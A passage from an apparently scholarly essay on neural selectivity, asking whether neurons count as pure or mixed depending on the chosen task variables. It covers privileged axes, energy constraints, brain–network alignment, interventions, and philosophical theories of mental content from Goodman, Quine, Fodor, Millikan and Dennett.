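New conditions can also break a symmetry between two lists of variables. In the example of the mouse that smelled fruit on another mouse's breath, we could describe every trial by breath and fruit or by breath and match. If we add cherry as a third fruit, breath and fruit still determine whether there is a match, but breath and match no longer always determine the fruit, because a mismatch after banana breath could be strawberry or cherry. Breath and match therefore can't describe a neuron that responds only to cherry. We could restore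 the symmetry by replacing "match" with a three-valued variable for how far the fruit is from the breath in the order banana, strawberry, cherry, but nothing about the fruits suggests that order.

### Why a neuron's own axis can be special

Researchers also choose axes for the population's activity. They can describe two neurons by their separate rates or by the rates' sum and difference, and a linear readout can use either pair. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that common measures of similarity between populations deliberately ignore such rotations of the axes. An axis is privileged if some fact about the system distinguishes it from rotated alternatives.

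Firing rates can't be negative. If two neurons fire at 5 and 15 spikes per second, the first rate minus the second is −10, so a neuron that carried this difference would need a baseline of at least 10 spikes per second, which takes extra spikes.

Each neuron also applies its own nonlinearity, so rotating the population before this step changes what the network computes. Suppose two artificial units receive inputs of 3 and −1 and set negative values to zero, an operation called rectification. Their outputs are 3 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become about 2.8 and 1.4, and rectification leaves both unchanged. Rotating them back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

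*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* counts a unit as selective for a task if it responds to stimuli in one context and rectification sets its output to zero in the other. Rescaling the unit's positive activations can remove an interaction, but it leaves this zero unchanged.

Anatomy can also single out neurons. A neuron sends its spikes along its own axon, so its targets receive its firing rate rather than a rotated combination of several neurons' rates. This is why the finding that striatum-projecting neurons carried integrated value is useful.

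However, we can know that an axis is privileged without knowing which variables best describe it. The reward neuron's rate may be a natural unit of activity, but we would still have to decide whether to describe it by expected value or by size and probability.

### When saving energy makes neurons pure

A theory of which variables neurons should encode would help researchers choose between rival sets. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, had already proved a result like Zhou and Klindt's, that non-negative activity and low energy use make neurons pure. Whittington and colleagues consider independent variables that each range from $-a$ to $a$, and neurons whose activity is a linear function of those variables plus a baseline. The population's total variance is fixed, so silencing all the neurons to save energy isn't an option. In such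 populations with the lowest mean squared activity, each neuron follows at most one variable.

The reason is that following both variables requires a higher baseline. Without a baseline, a neuron following $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ would fall to $-1.4a$ when $e_1$ is at its lowest and $e_2$ at its highest, so it needs a baseline of $1.4a$. A neuron following $e_1$ alone has the same variance but needs a baseline of only $a$.

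In a second theorem, the neurons have to reconstruct observations that mix the variables. The published statement was too broad, and the corrected version explicitly requires the neurons' activity to be linear in the variables and fixes the total size of the readout weights. In simulations with six hidden variables, shallow linear networks developed pure units only when all the constraints were present. Networks with nonlinear inputs had mixed units in their early layers and purer ones later, so even in this theory units can be mixed where a network still has nonlinear processing to do.

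Independence is a stricter condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the most important factor is whether the variables reach their extreme values in every combination. Their simplest case compares one mixed neuron with two pure neurons that each carry one of its two parts. Suppose the variables are uncorrelated, range from −1 to 1 and have equal weights of 1. Each pure neuron needs a baseline of 1, and since energy grows with the square of the baseline, the two together use $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ units of energy. If both variables can be −1 at once, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2 and uses 4 units. But if their sum never falls below −1.2, it needs a baseline of only 1.2 and uses 1.44 units, less than the two pure neurons.

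This gives us a reason to prefer one list of variables over another. Suppose two offers have values $a$ and $b$, each −1 or +1, and all four combinations occur. Then $a$ and $b$ reach every combination of their extremes, but their sum and difference don't, because the sum is 0 whenever the difference is at an extreme. The theory therefore predicts neurons that are pure for $a$ and $b$. If the experimenter instead chose offers whose sum and difference reached every combination of extremes, the theory would predict neurons that are pure for the sum and difference. However, we don't know whether the brain has adapted to the conditions in the experiment or to everything the animal has met before.

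Dorrell and colleagues apply the theory to two experiments on grid cells that seemed to conflict. Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing patterns warped towards rewarded places, mixing space with reward. Butler and colleagues found that the patterns rotated but stayed purely spatial. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's team alternated between fixed and random rewards, so every combination was possible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained artificial networks on both arrangements, the units became mixed only when every simulated room had fixed rewards.

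The theory explains both results well, but the explanation came after they were known, and the experiments may have differed in other relevant ways. The theory also assumes that the network reconstructs every condition perfectly, so a very rare combination influences the baseline as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations.

Researchers also can't prefer a list of variables just because it makes the neurons pure and then defend it by citing energy efficiency. They have to check independently that the variables reach their extremes in the required combinations and that the brain needs to represent them. Omitting a variable can also make pure neurons look mixed, as Dorrell and colleagues show with a simulated animal that tracks three objects. Each unit is pure for one object's position, but if an experimenter knows about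 only two of the objects and their positions are correlated with the third's, the units that encode the third look mixed.

### Agreement between brains and networks

If nothing favoured a neuron's own axis, different brains could carry the same information along unrelated axes. Suppose one population has two neurons that are pure for independent variables $z_1$ and $z_2$, while another has one neuron that follows their sum and one that follows their difference. Linear regression can predict each population perfectly from the other, but if we pair the neurons one to one, the best average correlation is 0.71. A score based on such pairings can therefore detect whether two populations share axes as well as information.

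Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed tests for shared axes and applied them to several kinds of neural data and to artificial networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different designs and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The networks weren't given human ideas about which axes are meaningful, so those ideas can't fully explain the agreement. Similar inputs could explain it, because natural images and sounds have their own structure.

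Stricter comparisons can also expose differences. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) broke the activity of three human visual pathways into sparse components and found clear differences between the components' response profiles. Yet networks trained on a single task predict activity across the human visual system surprisingly well, which suggests that the pathways are alike.

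In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help networks classify images. They trained 180 networks on small images while also pushing one layer of each towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Whichever layer they pushed, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But their measure of alignment reflects the information in the whole population as well as the tuning of its units, so pushing a network away from the reference may have damaged its information as well as rotating its axes.

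*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for shared axes. It considers two networks whose activity matches up to a linear transformation in two neighbouring layers. A rectified unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear transformation can't erase that kink. If one network has a kink at $z_1 = 0$ and the other at $z_1 + z_2 = 0$, and both kinks affect the next layer, that layer can't match linearly. So each unit whose kink affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network, up to scale. If a task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 units to affect the next layer through their kinks, at least 60% of the layer's units must have counterparts.

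Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, with rare exceptions, two networks that match at the end also match in their earlier layers, provided neither has redundant units in a precise sense. No one yet knows whether brains or ordinary trained networks meet this condition. The theorem doesn't require the shared units to be pure, so two networks could have the same mixed units.

Disagreement between the units of two networks is hard to interpret when the networks store more features than they have units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that a unit that is pure for one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features and found that the two networks in each pair mixed the same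 features differently. Replacing the units with SAE latents raised the matching score for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8, perhaps because the 8-unit networks had fewer features in common.

Ignoring the units' own axes doesn't solve this problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that similarity scores unaffected by rotation can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Under their assumptions, if each network mixes 1,000 features at random, two networks with identical features and 100 units each would score about 0.09 out of 1. Two networks with 500 units each would score about 0.17 even if they shared only half their features. Real networks may mix features in more similar ways, but a low score is still weak evidence that two systems represent different things.

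A match between neurons in two animals also can't settle what to call them. If both neurons fire at 8, 12, 12 and 20, their responses match whether we call them value neurons or mixed neurons. Differences between the animals are more informative. Suppose one animal values gambles at their expected value and the other is the gamble-loving one. If a neuron in each follows its own animal's subjective value, we need a different formula for each neuron when we use size and probability. With subjective value, the single formula $4 + 8V$ describes both, which is a good reason to prefer it.

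### What an intervention must show

A variable can account for much of a population's activity without mattering much to behaviour. *Representation Biases* describes how artificial networks represent some features more strongly than others because they are simpler, more common or at a different point in a sequence. Researchers therefore have to change the population's activity to find out which variables the rest of the system uses.

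If a direction in the activity carries value, moving the activity along it should change behaviour that depends on value by the predicted amount and leave other behaviour unchanged. Suppose we stimulate many neurons like the reward neuron while the animal sees an offer of one certain drop, raising their rates from 12 to 20. If the animal uses these rates as a measure of expected value, it should treat the offer like two certain drops. If we have also trained it to report the number of drops, it should still report one. A changed report would count against the view that these neurons affect behaviour only through value. An unchanged report would be weaker evidence for that view, because the animal could be getting the number from other neurons.

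Researchers also have to push in the right direction, which need not be the one they use for decoding. In the earlier example of demixed principal component analysis, the readout for pitch was $2r_1 - r_2$ and the readout for context was $2r_2 - r_1$, but a change of pitch moved the activity along (2, 1). Suppose the brain uses the same two readouts:

| Push | Change in pitch readout | Change in context readout |
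|---|---|---|
| Along the decoding direction (2, −1) | +5 | −4 |
| Along the direction in which pitch moves the activity (2, 1) | +3 | 0 |

An experimenter who pushed along the decoding direction would change both behaviours and might wrongly conclude that the brain doesn't separate pitch from context.

Rival directions can pass the same test if they overlap. If the time an animal will wait for a reward depends on activity along only one direction, pushing the activity along a rival direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it will still produce 90% of the effect, which few experiments could distinguish from 100%. A better test is to push only along the part of the rival direction that is at right angles to the first. This won't change the waiting time if the first direction is correct, but a push of the same size will produce about 44% of the full effect if the rival is correct.

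The pushed activity should also resemble natural activity. If a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second, trying to lower its rate by 8 only silences it, so the population's activity moves in a different direction from the one intended. Large increases can put the population in a state that the rest of the brain has never encountered, and the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the brain normally uses the population's activity.

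The result of an intervention also depends on which behaviours the experimenter chooses to measure. Suppose an animal licks one spout at a rate that depends on offer A and another at a rate that depends on offer B. Pushing the neural activity along the direction for A then changes only the licking at the first spout, which favours A and B as the variables. But suppose the experimenter instead measures how long the animal waits, which depends on the sum of the offers, and which offer it chooses, which depends on their difference. Pushing along the direction for the sum or the difference then changes only one of these behaviours, which favours the sum and difference as the variables.

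### When the grounds conflict or leave a tie

Different grounds can favour different variables in the same brain. Suppose half the neurons in a population are pure for offer A and half for offer B, while the animal's waiting depends on the sum of the offers and its choosing depends on their difference. The neurons' own axes favour A and B, which better describe what each neuron transmits. Interventions on the two behaviours favour the sum and difference, which better explain what controls waiting and choosing. A paper that calls these neurons pure or mixed should name the variables it uses and the reason for choosing them.

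Failed predictions should usually outweigh agreement across animals. If neurons in ten animals have the same rates for the original four offers, but all of them fire at 12 for four drops at even odds, that result is evidence against the expected-value account in all ten. The agreement might only reflect the animals' shared training. Failed interventions are weaker evidence against an account than failed predictions, because other neurons may compensate for the ones that researchers change.

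Two descriptions remain tied if we can compute each from the other in every possible condition and they predict the same effects of every intervention. Other ties are temporary. Breath and match worked as well as breath and fruit until we added a third fruit, and a new behaviour could distinguish A and B from their sum and difference.

Other ties are harder to break, especially in artificial networks with no privileged axes. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that transformers, the design behind most language models, have privileged axes in the hidden units that apply a nonlinearity but not in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Suppose two SAEs trained on the residual stream describe the months with different sets of three latents in the same plane, as in the earlier example. Either set can describe any push within the plane. Researchers can still test whether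 the plane carries the month and whether the network uses it, but they have no grounds for calling one set of latents the network's own.

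## What relative classification implies about content

Calling a neuron a value neuron usually implies more than that its activity varies with value. It implies that the neuron represents value. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and a state with content can be wrong. A map with a bridge in the wrong place, for example, still represents the bridge. Since a neuron's label can change with the task variables, its content may seem just as unsettled. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

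1. Whether a unit is pure or mixed depends on the variables researchers choose.
2. Nothing in the unit fixes that choice.
3. A unit's content is whatever it is selective for.
4. Therefore no fact settles what the unit represents, and its content is indeterminate.

### Where the argument can fail

A neuron's label depends on the chosen variables, but different labels can describe the same content. "Expected value" and "size times probability" are the same quantity, so if the reward neuron from earlier sections represents that quantity, it does so whether we call it pure or mixed.

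The two labels would ascribe different contents only if content were as fine-grained as words. People's thoughts can be that fine-grained. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, describes an explorer who calls a mountain "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" when he sees it from Nepal, and later learns that both names refer to the same peak. The explorer can use one name without the other, but the reward neuron has only one firing rate, so nothing in its activity corresponds to one description and not the other.

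Even if nothing in the unit itself fixes the choice of variables, something outside it could. A perfectly forged coin is physically identical to a genuine one, but it is still a forgery because of where it was made. A unit's connections, history and effects on behaviour could likewise favour one description. Privileged axes and interventions are evidence of this kind.

Equating what a neuron represents with what it is selective for is the least plausible step. The neuron whose firing followed only an animal's lean was selective for stimulus and choice, yet few people would say it represents either. Also, if a neuron represented whatever activates it, it could never misrepresent anything.

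Even if all three premises were true, they would imply only that content is relative to a list of variables. A tree can be to the left of a house from one side of the street and to the right from the other, without having an indeterminate location. To conclude that content is indeterminate, we would also have to assume that content can't be relative.

### Relative, undecided, complex or indeterminate

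Four claims are easy to run together here. The unit that fires for dogs and wolves illustrates how they differ:

| Claim | What it means for the unit | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is relative | It looks polysemantic if our words are "dog" and "wolf", but not if we have "canid" | A second vocabulary that changes the label |
| The evidence is undecided | Pictures without wolves fit "dog" and "canid" equally well | A gap in the probe set |
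| The content is complex | It represents "dog or wolf" | Responses to both, plus a theory linking responses to content |
| The content is indeterminate | No fact makes its content "dog" rather than "canid" | An argument that every relevant fact fits both |

Recoding the variables breath and fruit as breath and match is enough to show that whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends on the choice of task variables. Unfilmed movements, missing conditions and too few trials leave the evidence inconclusive, but better experiments can fix these problems.

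A question can have an answer even if the evidence doesn't settle it. Quine gives the example of a novice and an expert who both believe that all Indian nickels, which are American coins, have a buffalo on the back. If they saw one with a different back, the novice would conclude that there are two kinds, while the expert would call it a fake. They differ even if neither ever sees such a coin. Similarly, a unit that would fire for wolves differs from one that wouldn't, even if nobody tests either on wolves.

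A complex content can be determinate. If a neuron fires only when a banana follows banana breath, and its content is whatever it responds to, then it represents that combination and nothing else. Nonlinear mixing could therefore support the claim that a neuron's content is complex, but only given a theory that connects responses to content.

None of the earlier results shows that content is indeterminate. The closest are the SAE dictionaries that describe the months with different latents in the same plane, and the bell-curve variables that we could rotate without changing the data. But in both cases, the rival descriptions may be two ways of stating the same facts.

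### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that whether a property seems simple can depend on the words we start with. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" reverses the colours:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before the time | Grue | Bleen |
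| Not examined before the time | Bleen | Grue |

"Grue" needs an "or" in its definition if we start with green and blue, but "green" needs one if we start with grue and bleen, because a green object is either examined before a set time and grue, or not examined by then and bleen. A neuron that responds to green things therefore counts as pure when the task variable is colour, and as nonlinear mixed when the variables are grueness and time of examination. So the "or" in "dog or wolf" does not by itself show that a unit's content is disjunctive.

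Goodman was interested in induction. Every emerald examined before the chosen time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But these generalisations imply different things about emeralds not yet examined. Likewise, a green neuron and a grue neuron would respond identically to objects examined before the chosen time, but differently to the first green object examined after it. Grue is therefore an example of relative labels and undecided evidence, but not of indeterminate content.

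Goodman preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it more often in successful generalisations. Entrenchment is a poor guide to neurons because a neuron could follow a quantity for which no language has a word.

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that Goodman's argument depends on the two vocabularies being perfectly symmetrical. If some fact breaks the symmetry, we can use it to choose between them, and if no fact does, we can't rule out that they are different notations for the same facts.

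The argument for indeterminate content faces a similar dilemma. If a fact about the brain favours breath and fruit over breath and match, we can't choose the variables freely. Otherwise, the two lists of variables may be equivalent, in which case there is only one content to ascribe.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine made a stronger claim than Goodman did. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined the sentence's "stimulus meaning" as the stimulations that would prompt agreement and those that would prompt disagreement. Stimulus meaning is like a unit's responses to every possible input, including untested ones.

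Quine thinks the linguist can be right or wrong about the stimulus meaning of "gavagai". But the stimulus meaning doesn't settle whether the word applies to rabbits, brief stages of rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one is present, so are the others, and pointing at one means pointing at all three.

The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he first has to translate "the same". The same answers suggest that gavagais are rabbits if the local phrase means "are the same", but rabbit stages if it means "are stages of the same animal".

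Quine claims that complete translation manuals could differ in this way, fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He concludes that in such cases there isn't "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". In a later passage, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he adds that people's dispositions to speak can settle a question of meaning even if nobody knows what those dispositions are, so a question isn't indeterminate just because nobody knows the answer.

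Suppose one unit fires whenever a rabbit is in view, and another increases its activity by 1 for each rabbit. We could label them "rabbit" and "number of rabbits", or "undetached rabbit part" and "number of animals the parts belong to". If a unit that responds to dogs doesn't respond to a picture of a wolf, we can choose "dog" over "canid" as its label. But we can't use pictures to choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because no picture can show a rabbit without its undetached parts.

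There are two reasons to hesitate before applying Quine's conclusion to neurons. First, he admits that he has no pair of complete rival translation manuals to show, because producing a second would mean redoing the whole translation. Second, he leaves out what happens inside the speaker's head because he wants to study socially shared usage, and neuroscientists have no reason to accept that restriction. Quine does consider the objection that a bilingual's brain might settle the translation, and replies that another bilingual could speak the same way with different neural connections. But for someone who studies neural connections, that difference could settle the translation.

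Even if Quine is right, a unit's responses remain objective. He mentions islanders who reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have one short sentence they would accept for either a half-brother or a pelican, while English has a short expression only for half-brothers. Quine regards this as a real difference between the languages, which we can describe by what prompts speakers to agree. Whether pelicans and half-brothers seem unrelated depends on who is describing them, and the same is true of the inputs that a polysemantic unit responds to.

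### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a theory that bases content on causes can allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. The disjunction problem is to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

The unit from the section on labelling fired on 40 of 50 dogs, 40 of 50 wolves and nothing else. Its errors depend on the content we ascribe to it:

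| Supposed content | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 wolves | 10 dogs |
| Wolf | 40 dogs | 10 wolves |
| Canid | None | 10 dogs and 10 wolves |
| Exactly the inputs that activate it | None | None |

We can't choose the content by minimising errors, because that would always select the last row, and a unit with that content could never misrepresent anything. To say that the unit mistakes wolves for dogs, we need some other reason to choose "dog" as its content.

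### Causes, history and function

Fodor's solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, was that errors depend on correct responses but not the other way round. Wolves activate a dog unit only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped activating it, wolves would stop too, but dogs would still activate it if wolves stopped. The theory also has to explain what Fodor called robustness. Lancaster University's *Fodor* gives the example of a symbol that means "cow" even though things other than cows sometimes cause it.

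For an artificial network, we could get rough evidence by retraining it to remove one response and checking whether the other survives:

| Do wolves still activate it after we remove the response to dogs? | Do dogs still activate it after we remove the response to wolves? | Content suggested |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Dog |
| Yes | No | Wolf |
| Yes | Yes | Dog or wolf |
| No | No | Something dogs and wolves share |

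In practice, the unit probably responds to dogs and wolves through the same features, such as fur and a muzzle, so removing one response might also remove the other. If so, we couldn't tell whether the content is "canid" or "furry face with a muzzle". The test also can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because we can't remove one response and keep the other.

Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory fails to give conditions that are both sufficient for content and naturalistic, in that they don't presuppose any notion of meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't consider only hypothetical thinkers who satisfy his conditions, and must consider whether the required dependence holds in actual thinkers.

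The philosopher Paul Boghossian questions why we should expect such conditions to exist. He traces Fodor's search for them to the assumption that facts about meaning depend on physical facts, and says that this assumption needs justification. If it is false, physical facts might not determine a unit's content, even though something else does.

Other philosophers appeal to function. Suppose a network opens a flap in a door when our unit fires. The network's training pictures included dogs but no wolves, and its owners kept the network because it let their dogs in.

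Fred Dretske held that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. If the unit came to control the flap because it indicated dogs, then its response to a wolf would be an error. This explains how a unit can misrepresent something that reliably activates it. But every canid in the training pictures was a dog, so the unit indicated canids just as reliably, and the training record alone may not settle whether it gained control because it indicated dogs or because it indicated canids.

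For Ruth Millikan, a signal's content depends on whatever uses the signal, which here is the flap. The content is the condition that must hold for that user to succeed in the same way it did in the past. The owners kept the flap because dogs came through it, which favours "dog". Her approach also explains why we might say that a frog's visual signal represents food, even though any small, dark, moving object can trigger it. Snapping at such objects benefited the frog's ancestors because it got them food.

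Karen Neander focused more on what a sensory system has the function of responding to. Her account favours "small, dark and moving" for the frog, and something like "dog-shaped" for our unit. This fits how neuroscientists describe the features a visual neuron detects before they describe how the animal benefits. On this view, a wolf at the door may cause a harmful action without the unit misrepresenting the wolf's shape.

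On Nicholas Shea's account, content depends on the correlations that explain how internal processing produces outcomes stabilised by evolution, learning or a similar process. Researchers can use this to choose among the many things that correlate with a unit. If the flap's success depends on dogs in particular, the unit's correlation with dogs explains more than its correlation with canids.

Disagreement between these theories doesn't make content indeterminate, because one of them could be right. The correct theory would also give us a reason to prefer certain variables. If learning kept the reward neuron's connections because they helped the animal choose by expected value, the neuron would represent expected value, but it would still be nonlinear mixed for size and probability.

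But philosophers don't agree that any of these theories succeeds. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who said people there accept that nobody properly solved the disjunction problem. Its author disagrees and thinks the theories made important progress.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and the view that content exists only in an observer's interpretation. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks how many bits it takes to transmit a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

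To apply this test to the canid unit, suppose the probe set has 1,000 pictures, including the 50 dogs and 50 wolves, and the recipient of the message knows what each picture shows. Listing whether the unit fires for each picture takes 1,000 bits. Identifying one exception takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can single out one of 1,024 pictures.

| Description | Exceptions | Approximate length, excluding the label |
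|---|---|---|
| Full list | – | 1,000 bits |
| Fires for dogs | 50 | 500 bits |
| Fires for canids | 20 | 200 bits |

Both labels describe real patterns, and "canid" describes the responses more efficiently.

The test also explains why defining a variable as a neuron's own firing rate is unhelpful. Dennett considers a similar trick of naming each picture and transmitting only the name. A general system would need a name for every possible picture, so the names would be as long as the full list. Likewise, a variable made to fit one neuron makes that neuron pure without compressing anything.

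Dennett accepts that two real patterns can compete with nothing deeper to decide between them. He describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do, but interpret it as different idealised computers and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which computer it really is has no answer.

Someone who calls our unit a dog unit and someone who calls it a canid unit could disagree in the same way about its responses to wolves. Here "canid" summarizes the unit's responses better, but "dog" may be better if we also want to explain why the owners kept the flap. If we accept Dennett's view, our interests determine which of these we describe, but not how well either description works.

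The philosopher James McAllister raises the further problem that data contain many patterns, so if the world contains relatively few phenomena, we need to know which patterns are evidence of them. A pattern's having a short description doesn't guarantee that it is, as in the case of the neuron that followed a lean that wasn't filmed.

### Content as the scientist's contribution

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think scientists supply much of what we call a neuron's content. Their reasons differ, and most don't imply that all labels are equally good.

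Frances Egan separates the mathematical function a mechanism computes from the content a theorist assigns to it. She calls the content a gloss, which connects the computation to the problem the organism solves in its usual surroundings. Suppose two animals had the same multiplying circuit, but one used it to multiply reward size by probability and the other to multiply speed by time. The computation would be the same, but the gloss would be "expected value" for the first animal and "distance" for the second. Egan's distinction explains why content varies with surroundings and with what researchers want to explain, while the mechanism stays the same.

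Choosing the mathematical function also takes some interpretation, because the reward neuron's multiplication becomes addition if we subtract its baseline and use a log scale.

John Searle distinguishes features that things have in themselves, such as mass, from features that depend on observers, such as being a chair. He counts computation among the latter. He argues that with enough freedom in assigning symbols to molecules, we could describe the wall behind him as running a word processor. A neuron's label might depend on observers just as much.

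But an assignment made after the fact doesn't let us predict what would happen if the wall's "input" changed, whereas a good account of a neuron lets us predict its response to new offers. Searle also holds that conscious thoughts have content that doesn't depend on observers, so his argument casts doubt on labels for neurons without implying that people's thoughts are indeterminate.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018) argues against the idea that neurons encode variables, because such codes depend on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity doesn't carry. The reward neuron fires at 12 spikes per second both for a certain reward of one drop and for an even chance of two drops. If an experimenter always uses a probability of 0.5, a rate of 12 seems to mean "two drops". If rewards are always certain, the same rate seems to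 mean "one drop". The experimenter knows which experiment is running, but no one could work that out from the rate alone.

Brette also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. In a reply to commentators, *Neural coding* (2019), he calls the underlying picture a bureaucratic model of the brain. He prefers to think of representation as a process in which an animal relates its sensations to its actions.

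This is a strong objection to reading content off a table of firing rates. It is weaker against Millikan's or Shea's theories, which already take into account how the rest of the system uses the signal. A population might also carry information that one neuron lacks. For example, a second neuron that is pure for probability would distinguish the two offers.

Mazviita Chirimuuta emphasises how much scientists have to simplify the brain to study it. They restrict what an animal does, hold most conditions constant and average over trials. She compares the resulting knowledge to touch, which depends on both the hand and the object. On this view, a tuning curve is a real result of interacting with the brain, but not a picture of what the neuron does outside the experiment. This supports the claim that the labels "mixed" and "pure" depend on a scientist's perspective, but it doesn't settle whether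 the animal's own states have determinate content.

### The comparison with velocity

Relative descriptions can be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone can convert one figure to the other, and neither is the "real" velocity. The conversion also preserves some facts. If another passenger walks forward at 2 metres per second, their velocities differ by 1 metre per second in both descriptions.

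Pure and mixed selectivity are like velocity in this respect. When we recoded the values of two offers as their sum and difference, a pure neuron became linear mixed, but its predicted firing rates stayed the same. According to Dennett, the philosopher Donald Davidson similarly compared Quine's translation manuals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

Physics describes the same world as particles at one scale and as continuous matter at another. Wallace (2024) argues that Dennett's real patterns explain only part of how such descriptions fit together, and he explains the rest by treating mathematical structure as more basic than the objects we use to describe it. For a neuron, the corresponding structure would be the relation between conditions and firing rates, which stays the same when we rename the variables.

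The comparison with frames of reference works less well for vocabularies that we can't convert into each other. We can calculate a passenger's speed over the ground from her speed in the train and the train's own speed, but we can't tell from the word "canid" whether an animal is a dog. Lists of variables can also differ in quality, whereas the laws of physics take the same form in all steadily moving frames. For example, expected value may predict a neuron's responses to new offers when a rival variable fails.

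The most important difference is that changing the reference frame from the train to the ground never turns a correct measurement into a mistake, whereas changing the unit's content from "canid" to "dog" turns 40 correct responses into false alarms. Dennett makes a similar objection to Davidson. He imagines two interpreters who agree about most of a person's beliefs but sometimes predict different actions, a kind of disagreement that cannot arise between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Each interpreter is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve their account.

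Someone who accepts Egan's view could treat error as relative too. The unit would be wrong about a wolf relative to the label "dog" and right relative to "canid", just as the passenger has two speeds. But this would not explain how a state can be mistaken even if nobody has labelled it, which is what Fodor, Dretske and Millikan set out to explain.
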